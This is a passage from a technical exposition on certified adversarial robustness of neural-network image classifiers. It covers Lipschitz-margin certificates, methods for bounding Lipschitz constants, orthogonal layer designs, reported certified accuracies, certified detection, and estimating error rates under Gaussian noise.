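*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a double cone. Plotted against position, the lead over class $j$ must stay between two straight lines of slope $\pm L_{yj}$ that cross at $x$, so it cannot reach zero before the falling line does. A class other than the runner-up can determine the radius. If the runner-up trails by 1 point with $L_{yj} = 1$, it allows a radius of 1, but another class that trails by 2 points with $L_{yj} = 4$ reduces the radius to 0.5.

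With the smallest valid constants, the pairwise radius is at least as large as the $\sqrt{2}$ version, because $L_{yj}$ is at most $\sqrt{2}L$. It can be much larger, since adding the same quantity to every score doesn't affect the pairwise constants. For example, adding the image's average brightness to every score leaves every prediction and every $L_{yj}$ unchanged but can raise $L$. Tsuzuku and colleagues used a pairwise version in their experiments. If the last layer is linear with weight vector $w_i$ for class $i$, and the layers before it have Lipschitz constant $L_{\text{sub}}$ together, then $L_{\text{sub}}\|w_y - w_j\|$ is a valid $L_{yj}$.

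A two-class network often has one score $F$, positive for one class and negative for the other. That score is already a difference between class scores, so the radius is $|F(x)|$ divided by the Lipschitz constant of $F$, again without the $\sqrt{2}$.

For an $\ell_p$ norm on both inputs and scores, Brau and colleagues give the factor $2^{1/q}$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. This factor is $\sqrt{2}$ for Euclidean length ($p = 2$), 2 for the largest single change ($p = \infty$) and 1 for the sum of absolute changes ($p = 1$). $L$ also depends on the norm, so these factors alone don't show which norm gives the most useful certificate.

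### A margin is not a distance

With a margin of 1 and $L = 1$, the radius is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't change the predictions or move the decision boundary. The margin and $L$ both become 10, so the radius is still 0.71. With two classes, however, the softmax probability of the predicted class rises from 73% to 99.995%, so the rescaled network appears far more confident but is no more robust.

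A large margin alone therefore does not establish robustness. An image with margin 20 on a network with $L = 200$ has a certified radius of 0.07, a tenth of the radius in the example above. The margin is a difference between scores, while the distance to the nearest error is a length in input space. $L$ has units of score per unit of input distance, so dividing the margin by $L$ converts it into an input distance.

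The vocabulary invites confusion, because in work on support vector machines "margin" usually means the distance in input space. For linear classifiers the conversion is exact. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, show that with scores $f_j(x) = w_j \cdot x$ the pairwise radius

$$\min_{j \neq y} \frac{(w_y - w_j)\cdot x}{\|w_y - w_j\|}$$

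equals the distance to the boundary. A neural network's lead can shrink slowly at first and faster later, or turn back up, and the radius is then only a lower bound.

### Local and global constants

Szegedy and colleagues had already multiplied the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers in 2013 to explain why small perturbations could have large effects. Hein and Andriushchenko turned the idea into what they describe as the first formal guarantee for individual inputs. They used a local constant: let $L_{yj}(x, \rho)$ be the length of the longest gradient of $f_y - f_j$ within distance $\rho$ of $x$. Along the straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$, the lead cannot shrink by more than the length of the line times the steepest slope on it. This gives

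$$R(x) = \max_{\rho > 0}\ \min\left\{\min_{j \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{L_{yj}(x, \rho)},\ \rho\right\}.$$

The certified radius cannot exceed $\rho$ because the slope bound holds only within distance $\rho$ of the input. Suppose the lead is 1 and the slope stays below 0.5 within distance 1. Dividing the lead by the slope bound gives 2, but the certified radius is only 1. If the slope bound rises to 0.6 within distance 1.5, the quotient is 1.67 and the certified radius is 1.5. If it rises to 0.8 within distance 2, the certified radius drops to 1.25. Hein and Andriushchenko found the best $\rho$ by binary search.

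They tested the formula on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the radius from a global constant averaged 13% to 69% of the radius from a local one, depending on the dataset and the training method. For deeper networks, the computation needed for their local bound grew too quickly to be practical. Weng and colleagues extended the theory to ReLU networks, whose scores have no gradient at some points. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) combines a local constant for the whole score vector with the $\sqrt{2}$ condition.

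Hein and Andriushchenko also argued against global constants in principle. They reasoned that an ideal classifier is almost constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, so its global constant reflects only the sharp transitions. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* points to a counterexample. Suppose the closest examples of two classes lie a distance $c$ apart. A score that falls from $+1$ on one class to $-1$ on the other needs a slope of only $2/c$, and dividing the score by the slope certifies every example out to $c/2$. No classifier can guarantee a larger radius for both examples in the closest pair, since the balls around them would overlap. A classifier can therefore be ideally robust with a gentle slope everywhere, although ordinary training does not particularly favor such a classifier.

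Tsuzuku and colleagues bounded the global Lipschitz constant of the whole network, after which each certificate takes a single run of the network on the image. During training they added $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ to the score of every wrong class, where $c$ is the radius they wanted, so the network had to learn margins large enough to certify that radius. For a 16-layer network on photographs of house numbers, they certified more than half of the test images at radii above 0.029. That is a tiny distance, but they knew of no larger network that had been certified.

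### From single images to a test set

A classifier has a different radius on every image. The usual summary is certified accuracy at radius $r$: the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least $r$. Here are five invented images on a network with $L = 1$:

| Image | Margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.71 |
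| D | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| E (wrong label) | −3.0 | 0 |

Certified accuracy is 80% at radius 0, where it equals ordinary accuracy. It drops to 60% at 0.25, 40% at 0.5 and 20% at 1, and is zero beyond 1.41. It is a non-increasing step function of $r$. At each radius it is a lower bound on the classifier's adversarial robustness on these images, because an image without a large enough certificate may still be robust.

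The average certified radius is 0.52, which equals the area under the curve because an image with radius $R$ adds one-fifth to the curve's height from 0 to $R$. A single very stable image can dominate the average. A classifier that got four of the five images wrong and certified the last one out to 2.6 would also average 0.52, with an accuracy of 20%. Hein and Andriushchenko reported averages and Tsuzuku and colleagues reported medians, so their headline figures are not directly comparable.

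The network's error on image E is stable. The wrong class leads the runner-up by 3 points, so by the theorem the network gives the same wrong label under any perturbation shorter than 2.12. Counting this radius as robustness would nearly double the average, to 0.95. Massena and colleagues avoid this by setting the radius to zero whenever the prediction is wrong.

### What a small radius can mean

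A certified radius of 0.05 can mean either that an error is close or that the bound is loose. If an attack on the same image finds an error at distance 0.06, the image is fragile. If the best attack needs a perturbation of length 2, the nearest error lies somewhere between 0.05 and 2, and narrowing that range takes a tighter bound or a stronger attack. An error closer than the certified radius would mean there is a mistake in $L$, the code or the arithmetic.

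Tsuzuku and colleagues measured where the slack comes from on a small network for 28-by-28 images. They split the gap between certificate and attack into a chain, with the constants here taken for pairwise differences:

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{L_{\text{computed}}} \leq \frac{\text{margin}}{L_{\text{global}}} \leq \frac{\text{margin}}{L_{\text{local}}} \leq \text{smallest perturbation that causes an error}.$$

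| Source of slack | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound above the true global constant | 39.9 times | 1.42 times |
| Global constant above the local one | 1.13 times | 1.02 times |
| Local certificate below the attack's perturbation | 1.82 times | 1.15 times |

For the ordinary network, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation the attack needed was 0.97, about 80 times as large. Nearly all of the gap came from overestimating the network's slope, so the small certificates gave very little information about where the errors were. After Lipschitz-margin training, the median certified radius was 1.02, and the attack's perturbations were typically only 1.72 times as long as the certified radius.

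The middle row is also relevant to the dispute over global constants. The global constant there was barely worse than the local one, so the large advantage that Hein and Andriushchenko measured for local bounds may come more from how they calculated the global bound than from sharp transitions in the network. This evidence is weak, though, because Tsuzuku and colleagues could only estimate the true constants from the largest gradients they found, and those estimates may be too low.

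Even with a perfect $L$, the bound can be loose for two other reasons. The proof assumes that the scores change at the maximum rate, in the most damaging combination, all the way to the boundary, and few networks behave this way at every input. The certified ball also contains inputs that are not images, with pixel values below 0 or above 1. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that these inputs can be excluded when computing the local slope, and their attack stays within the valid range.

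Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as separate properties. A network can be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. Certifying a linear classifier is easy, even when every input lies very close to the decision boundary.

### Why an estimate is not a certificate

Exact local Lipschitz constants are slow to compute, so CLEVER, introduced by Weng and colleagues in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimates them. It samples random points near the image and computes the gradient of the score difference at each. It then estimates the maximum slope using extreme value theory, the statistics of largest observations, and divides the score difference at the original image by that slope. The method works for any network and is fast enough for large ImageNet models. Its scores broadly agreed with the size of the perturbations that strong attacks needed.

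The largest gradient in a sample is never longer than the true maximum, so an estimate of $L$ based on it can be too small, which makes the radius too large. Extrapolating from the sample may correct this, but isn't guaranteed to. Suppose the lead over a rival stays at 1 out to distance 0.5 in one direction and then drops to $-1$ within the next 0.001, while the function is almost flat everywhere else. The slope in the drop is 2,000. If the drop occupies a tiny share of the ball around the image, thousands of random points will miss it, much as random noise misses the nearest error. The estimated radius could be 10 or more when the true distance is about 0.5.

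Weng and colleagues accurately describe CLEVER as an estimate of a lower bound, but such an estimate can exceed the quantity it is supposed to bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues state that an approximate Lipschitz constant cannot provide certification, and they cite Ian Goodfellow's critique, *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are uninformatively small at most points even though its output changes sharply elsewhere. CLEVER scores remain useful for comparing networks, but they do not prove robustness.

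### Limits of the guarantee

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) works out what a Euclidean certificate covers when the attacker measures perturbation size differently. For a CIFAR-10 image with radius 0.71, the certificate covers attacks that change every value by less than $0.71/\sqrt{3{,}072} = 0.013$, about three brightness steps. An attacker who may change each value by more than that could succeed. Certificates of this kind also rarely cover slight rotations or shifts of a photograph, which can produce a large Euclidean change that no person would object to.

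The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round the scores, the weights and the bound on $L$, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer. A careful implementation has to subtract an allowance for these errors. Cullen and colleagues mention floating-point attacks among the problems researchers found when they examined how privacy and security guarantees behave in deployed code.

Cullen and colleagues' main objection is that a certificate does not show someone running a classifier whether its prediction is correct. Each certificate applies to one input, and a deployed system has no correct labels to check against. If an attacker has already pushed an image deep into the wrong class, the network can certify the wrong prediction as readily as a right one. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, regardless of which label is correct. They add that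 published radii can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and they recommend sharing the radii only with trusted users.

The certificate can still be useful for an image that may have been attacked. Suppose the attacker can move an image by at most 0.5 and the system receives one with a certified radius of 0.71. The original lies within 0.5 of the received image, so the network gives both the same label. If that label is wrong, it was also wrong before the attack. This reasoning depends on a reliable limit on how far the attacker can move the image, and real attackers may not stay within one.

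Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that partial protection is better than none. They accept that certificates can improve security, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent about everything the guarantee does not cover. They support this prediction partly by analogy with privacy guarantees that became advertising material. The concern does not affect the theorem's validity, but it gives developers a reason to state the norm, the radius and the assumed attacker with every certificate.

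## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a neural network

Computing a certified radius requires a valid value for $L$. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that finding the exact constant of a general network is NP-hard. In practice, researchers either compute an upper bound for an existing network or build a network whose bound is known before training.

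### Multiplying the layer norms

A feed-forward network applies its layers one after another, and their constants multiply. If $h$ has constant $L_h$ and $g$ has constant $L_g$, then

$$\|g(h(x)) - g(h(x'))\| \leq L_g\,\|h(x) - h(x')\| \leq L_g L_h\,\|x - x'\|.$$

A linear layer computes $Wx + b$. The vector $b$ cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the layer's constant is the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector. This is the spectral norm of $W$, equal to its largest singular value:

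$$\|W\| = \max_{\|v\| = 1} \|Wv\|.$$

A convolution is also a linear map, and its spectral norm is that of the map on the whole image, not of the small grid of filter weights.

The activation function between two linear layers adds nothing to the bound if its slope is never more than 1. ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so it cannot move two numbers farther apart. Some activations are flatter than that. Luo and colleagues show that the constant of the sigmoid function is 1/4, where earlier work had used 1. The value 1 is still valid, but it wastes a factor of four at every sigmoid layer. For a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_K$, the bound is

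$$L \leq \|W_1\| \times \|W_2\| \times \dots \times \|W_K\|.$$

Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, need a separate rule because the Lipschitz bounds of added functions are summed. A block $x + g(x)$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1 + L_g$, where $L_g$ is the constant of $g$. If $L_g = 1$ in every block, the network's bound doubles with each block and reaches 1,024 after ten.

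### Power iteration

The usual way to compute a spectral norm is power iteration. It starts from a random vector $v$ of length 1 and repeatedly replaces it with $W^\top W v$, rescaled to length 1. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the part of $v$ along the $i$-th singular direction by $\sigma_i^2$, the square of the corresponding singular value, so $v$ gradually aligns with the direction that $W$ stretches most. The estimate of the norm is $\|Wv\|$.

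For a matrix with singular values 4 and 3, power iteration starting from equal parts of both singular directions gives estimates of 3.54, 3.78, 3.92 and 3.97. They approach 4 from below because the matrix cannot stretch a vector of length 1 by more than its spectral norm. Stopping early therefore gives an $L$ that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration as a safe alternative, since it works on the whole matrix and approaches the norm from above.

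Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray formally checked the reference code for GloRo, a well-known training method for certified networks, and found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the code certified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples within that distance were more common than the certificate allowed.

### Why the product is loose

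Suppose a network has two linear layers with norms 3 and 4 and a ReLU between them. The product of the norms gives $L \leq 12$, so an image with margin 6 has a certified radius of $6/(\sqrt{2} \times 12) = 0.35$. If the true constant is 5, the same margin gives a certified radius of $6/(\sqrt{2} \times 5) = 0.85$.

Two small matrices show how this can happen:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

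$W_1$ stretches the horizontal direction most, and $W_2$ the vertical. Together they stretch the horizontal direction by 3 and the vertical by 5, so the product bound of 12 is too large. The bound would be exact only if the direction each layer stretches most were mapped onto the direction the next layer stretches most. It also doesn't account for ReLUs that are switched off.

These losses compound across layers. If the bound overstates the slope by a factor of 1.5 at each junction between layers, it is 38 times too large for a ten-layer network, which has nine junctions, and about 2,200 times too large for a twenty-layer network. This kind of looseness accounts for most of the gap that Tsuzuku and colleagues found between certificates and attacks on their ordinary network.

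A tighter bound would not give every network a useful certificate, because some networks really are that steep. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of about 146. Even the exact global Lipschitz constant could not certify a radius larger than that distance for this image. In the same plot, a network built to have $L = 1$ certifies a radius of about 0.24.

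### Local bounds

A local bound only has to hold within some distance $\rho$ of one image, so it can ignore units that output zero throughout that region. The input to a first-layer ReLU unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ is $w \cdot x + b$. Moving the image by up to $\rho$ changes this input by at most $\rho\|w\|$, so if it is below $-\rho\|w\|$ at the original image, the unit outputs zero throughout the region. One can then delete the unit's row from $W_1$ and its column from $W_2$ before computing the norms.

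In the two-layer example, suppose the vertical unit has a pre-activation of −2. Its weight vector has length 1.25, so the unit stays off for any step shorter than 1.6. Within that distance, the norms of the remaining weights are 3 and 1, and a margin of 6 certifies a radius of $6/(\sqrt{2} \times 3) = 1.41$, four times the radius from the global product.

The local bound has to be computed for every image, while a global bound is computed only once, and the certified radius still cannot exceed $\rho$. The range of values a unit might receive also widens from layer to layer, so fewer units in deeper layers are provably off. At large $\rho$ or great depth, the local bound approaches the global one.

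### Networks built to have L = 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the network, and the certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm achieves this, but then only vectors along the direction the matrix stretches most keep their length. A signal that shrinks to 80% at each of twenty layers ends at about 1% of its original size, too small to produce a useful margin.

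Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem. They satisfy $W^\top W = I$, so

$$\|Wv\|^2 = v^\top W^\top W v = \|v\|^2,$$

and every direction keeps its length. No direction is stretched more than another, so misalignment between layers cannot occur, and for a stack of orthogonal matrices the product bound is exact.

Ordinary gradient steps destroy orthogonality, and Brau and colleagues sort the remedies by where they act. Parseval networks, an early approach, add a penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$ to the loss. This keeps the matrices close to orthogonal but guarantees nothing. Other methods train an unrestricted matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one each time the network runs. The block reflector layer of Lai and colleagues, for instance, trains a tall matrix $V$ and uses

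$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

Here $W = I - 2P$, where $P$ is the projection onto the column space of $V$, so $W$ flips the sign of the part of its input in that space and leaves the rest unchanged. Since $P^2 = P$, it follows that $W^2 = I - 4P + 4P = I$, and because $W$ is symmetric, it is orthogonal. The formula needs no iterative approximation, which matters because a layer whose norm is slightly above 1 invalidates the certificate. Lai and colleagues report that two rival constructions that do approximate can violate the orthogonality constraint. One truncates an infinite series, and the other uses a Newton method that became unstable in their tests.

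Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because making each filter orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. Lai and colleagues move the image into the frequency domain, where a convolution that wraps around the image edges splits into a separate matrix for each frequency. They then make each matrix orthogonal. This method requires arithmetic with complex numbers throughout training.

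Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) drop convolutions in *LipNeXt*. They prove that a filter applied to a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves length only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which means it can only shift the channel and possibly change its sign. A filter that averages neighbouring pixels, for example, wipes out a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1. A LipNeXt block shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. The optimiser updates these matrices within the set of orthogonal matrices, so no conversion is needed. A LipNeXt network with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 for an 86-million-parameter network of block reflector layers.

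### Activations that preserve length

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but discards information. For example, it maps both (−2, 3) and (−1, 3) to (0, 3), so two inputs a distance of 1 apart become identical. GroupSort, which Anil, Lucas and Grosse introduced in 2019, instead divides the units into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it is also called MaxMin and maps (−2, 3) to (3, −2). Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the vector and of the gradient passed back through it.

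The absolute value function illustrates the advantage of MaxMin over ReLU when weight vectors are limited to length 1. The natural ReLU construction is $|t| = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$, whose two weight vectors, $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$, both have length $\sqrt{2}$. Scaling each down to length 1 gives $|t|/2$, which has half the slope allowed. MaxMin applied to $(t/\sqrt{2}, -t/\sqrt{2})$ gives $(|t|/\sqrt{2}, -|t|/\sqrt{2})$, and the output weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ turn this into exactly $|t|$. LipNeXt uses the absolute value itself as its activation, on a chosen share of the coordinates. Hu and colleagues show that MaxMin is a special case of this activation, up to a rotation.

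Skip connections can also make up for ReLU's losses if their form keeps the constant at 1. The convex potential layer computes

$$x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b).$$

Wherever the pattern of active units is fixed, the layer's slope is $I - 2W^\top D W/\|W\|^2$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. The matrix $W^\top D W/\|W\|^2$ has eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so the slope has eigenvalues between −1 and 1 and never lengthens a vector.

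### Losses that reward margin

A network with $L = 1$ can still have certificates too small to be useful. A correctly classified image with a margin of 0.01 counts fully toward accuracy, but its certified radius is only 0.007. To certify radius $r$, training has to raise the margin above $\sqrt{2}\,r$.

Ordinary cross-entropy, which penalises a low softmax probability for the correct class, is poor at enlarging the margin. Its effect depends on the temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax. At a temperature of 0.05, a two-class network with a margin of 0.3 already gives the correct class a probability of 99.8%. Training then does little to enlarge the margin further, although the radius is just 0.21. A higher temperature keeps the margin growing and improves certified accuracy at large radii. According to Brau and colleagues, it also lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy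 on unperturbed images.

Lipschitz-margin training, from 2018, built the target radius into the loss by raising the scores of the wrong classes. GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, instead adds one extra class that means "not certified". Its score is

$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x) + \sqrt{2}\,L r,$$

where $y$ is here the class with the highest score. Suppose the top two scores are 4.0 and 3.0 and $L = 1$. At $r = 0.5$ the extra class scores 3.71 and loses, so the prediction is certified. At $r = 1$ it scores 4.41 and wins. Ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one, then trains for accuracy and certification together.

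Later losses are designed to allocate limited margin more carefully. EMMA, a 2023 loss that LipNeXt also uses, encourages the large radius mainly against the rival class that is close. Lai and colleagues prove that the lower bound on margin loss is higher for a network of low capacity, so such a network cannot give every image a large margin. Their logit annealing loss reduces the reward for images whose margin is already ample, which leaves more capacity for the others.

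### What the constraint costs

Limiting $L$ to 1 does not by itself reduce clean accuracy, since rescaling the scores leaves every prediction unchanged. Any loss of accuracy comes from requiring a margin and from the restricted layers used to make the bound easy to compute.

Two nearby images of different classes cannot both have a large radius, so a loss that requires a large radius cannot be satisfied on every image. Training for a larger radius can also lower accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained their largest LipNeXt network for ImageNet separately for two radii. The version for radius 0.14 classifies 57.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 41.0% for the version for radius 1.

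It is less clear how much the restricted layers limit what a network can represent and learn. Anil and colleagues proved that norm-limited GroupSort networks can approximate any function with the same Lipschitz constant, but their proof measures distance by the largest single change, and it is not obvious that the result carries over to Euclidean length. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that ReLU networks with suitable skip connections can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed set. Both results cover functions with a single output, and the question is open for a vector of class scores. Even if a good approximation exists, training may not find it. Hu and colleagues remark that earlier Lipschitz networks often failed to fit even the training data of CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes.

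### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

LipNeXt appears to have the highest published certified accuracies for networks of this kind. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues report certified accuracy, as a percentage of test images, at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42).

| Network for CIFAR-10 | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
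|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| Block reflector network | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| Block reflector network | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |

The generated images come from a diffusion model, and at large radii they affect certified accuracy more than the choice of network does. Adding them to the training set of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt raised its certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 43.3% to 54.9%. With generated images, the largest LipNeXt beats the much smaller block reflector network by only 1.3 points at that radius, although it leads by 5.5 points in clean accuracy. Without them, a bigger network can do worse. A 64-million-parameter LipNeXt certified 45.9% at radius 0.42, more than the 256-million-parameter version.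 AOL, a network from 2022, reached 49.0% at that radius without generated images, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

ImageNet, with a thousand classes of larger photographs, is much harder.

| Network for ImageNet | Parameters | Generated training images | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| Block reflector network | 86 million | yes | 0.14 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
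| Block reflector network | 86 million | no | 0.14 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| LiResNet (2023) | 51 million | no | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |

Hu and colleagues describe the improvement at radius 0.14 as 3%, which fits the comparison without generated data. The improvement over the best earlier result is half a percentage point, with a network 23 times as large. The gain at radius 1 is more impressive, but the only earlier network in that comparison is small.

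Larger networks seem to achieve higher certified accuracy. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt fourfold raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping at around 64 layers. Radius 1 is still small for a 224 by 224 image, which has 150,528 values. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over them changes each by less than one brightness step.

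These percentages are also correct only if the finished network's matrices are orthogonal. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers and an approximate update, and it restores orthogonality, up to rounding error, once per pass through the data. Brau and colleagues caution that the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic used throughout the pipeline. If rounding left each of 32 layers with a norm of 1.004, the product would be 1.14 and every certified radius would be 14% too large.

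### Certified detection for pre-trained classifiers

Most classifiers in use have no useful bound on $L$, and retraining them takes a lot of compute. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. The certificate guarantees that the detector rejects an attack, not that the prediction stays the same.

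Let $\hat m(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up, whether or not the prediction is right. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image $x$ to $x'$, at most $\varepsilon$ away, and the prediction changes from class $a$ to class $b$. Class $a$ led $b$ by at least $\hat m(x)$ before and trails it by at least $\hat m(x')$ afterwards. The difference between the two scores can change by at most $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$, so

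$$\hat m(x') \leq \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon - \hat m(x) \leq \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon.$$

A successful attack within the limit must therefore have a small margin. With a valid global $L$, a detector that rejects every input with a margin of at most $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$ catches all such attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network with known $L$, it also rejected 10.5% of clean images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 58.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Zhang and colleagues report higher rates, 22% and 86%, for a baseline that rejects inputs whose certified radius is below $\varepsilon$. The two rules are essentially the same when they use the same constant, so the baseline's higher rates presumably come from a looser constant.

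For a pre-trained network, the detector replaces $L$ with a local estimate $L'$. It takes the input $z$ it has received and searches within distance $\varepsilon$ for a point $z'$ where the predicted class loses its lead. Write $m_z(z')$ for that class's remaining lead at $z'$, which is negative if the label has changed. The estimate and the rejection rule of the basic detector are

$$L' = \frac{\hat m(z) - m_z(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{reject if} \quad \hat m(z) + m_z(z') \leq \sqrt{2}\,L'\varepsilon.$$

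Substituting $L'$ into the rule reduces it to $m_z(z') \leq 0$, so the detector attacks the input itself and rejects it if the label changes. The clean original of a successfully attacked image lies within $\varepsilon$ and has a different label, so a perfect search would always find a label change, but a real search can miss it. A second version of the detector also searches for a nearby point with a high margin and uses it to set the threshold.

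The formal guarantee covers an attack only if $L'$ is at least

$$L^* = \frac{\hat m(x) + \hat m(x')}{\sqrt{2}\,\|x' - x\|},$$

and, for the second version, a similar condition plus a successful search. $L^*$ depends on the clean image $x$, which the defender never sees. Researchers can check the condition in an experiment, where they have the original, but someone running the detector cannot tell whether it holds for a particular input. An accepted input therefore comes with no certificate.

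On a standard CIFAR-10 network, both versions rejected every successful attack in the main test, and the guarantee covered 62% to 83% of these attacks. The share of clean images rejected rose from about 15% at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ to about 93% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where the detector is hardly usable. On an ImageNet network, the second version rejected over 99% of attacks, and the guarantee covered 64% to 80% of them. It also rejected 9% to 54% of clean images.

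Coverage also depends on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues designed an attack to maximise the margin of the wrong class, the basic detector still caught every case on CIFAR-10, but the guarantee covered only 3% to 24% of them. Using the largest of several local estimates restored coverage to at least 96.5%, but it took longer to compute and caused a few more clean images to be rejected.

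## Measuring accuracy under isotropic Gaussian noise

Counting mistakes on noisy copies of an image requires no bound on $L$ and no access to the network's weights. The number of copies limits how precisely the count estimates the error rate, and the result also depends on how the noise is processed before it reaches the network.

### The sampling procedure

To measure the noise error rate $q$ of one image $x$ with a known label:

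1. Fix the pixel scale (here 0 to 1), the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of draws $n$.
2. Draw $n$ independent noise vectors $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ from $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$.
3. Classify each noisy copy $x + \delta_i$.
4. Count the copies that get a label other than the correct one. Call this number $k$.
5. Report $\hat q = k/n$ with a confidence interval.

The count $k$ follows a binomial distribution, so $\hat q$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. With 10 errors in 1,000 draws, the estimate is 1% and its standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.48% to 1.83%, so even with 1,000 draws the upper end is nearly four times the lower end.

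If there are no errors in 1,000 draws, the standard error formula returns zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. The correct upper bound is the largest error rate at which a run of 1,000 correct labels would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1 - q)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%.$$

If $n$ draws produce no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about $3/n$. Showing that the error rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million draws without an error.

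Each of these bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so across 10,000 test images, up to about 500 could be wrong. Dividing the 5% by the number of images makes all 10,000 bounds hold at once with 95% confidence, but it raises the bound for an error-free run of 1,000 draws from 0.3% to 1.2%.

### From one image to a test set

The mean noise error rate of a classifier is the average of $q$ over images. Let $N$ be the number of test images and $q_i$ the error rate of image $i$. With $n$ draws per image, the variance of the estimated mean is

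$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q_i)}{N} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[q_i(1 - q_i)]}{Nn}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of test images and the second from the random noise. Extra draws per image shrink only the second term. If a network has 77.5% accuracy on 10,000 images, with one noisy copy of each, the standard error of that accuracy is about 0.4 percentage points. Drawing 100 copies of each image and treating them as a million independent trials would give 0.04 points, which is far too small for predicting performance on new images.

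One noise draw per image can be enough to estimate the mean error rate, but it doesn't measure how the errors are spread across images. A mean error rate of 10% could occur because the network misclassifies a tenth of the images every time or because it misclassifies every image one time in ten. Ford and colleagues computed the error rate of each CIFAR-10 test image for a network trained and tested on noise with $\sigma = 0.1$. About 40% of the images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand, so the errors were not confined to a few difficult images.

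Finding such images takes many draws. If a classifier's error rate on an image is exactly one in a thousand, 1,000 draws will produce no errors 37% of the time, so a count of images with at least one observed error will miss many of them.

The test images must also be new to the network. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested a network at $\sigma = 0.15$, it labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images, even though both sets had freshly drawn noise.

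### Ways to summarise the results

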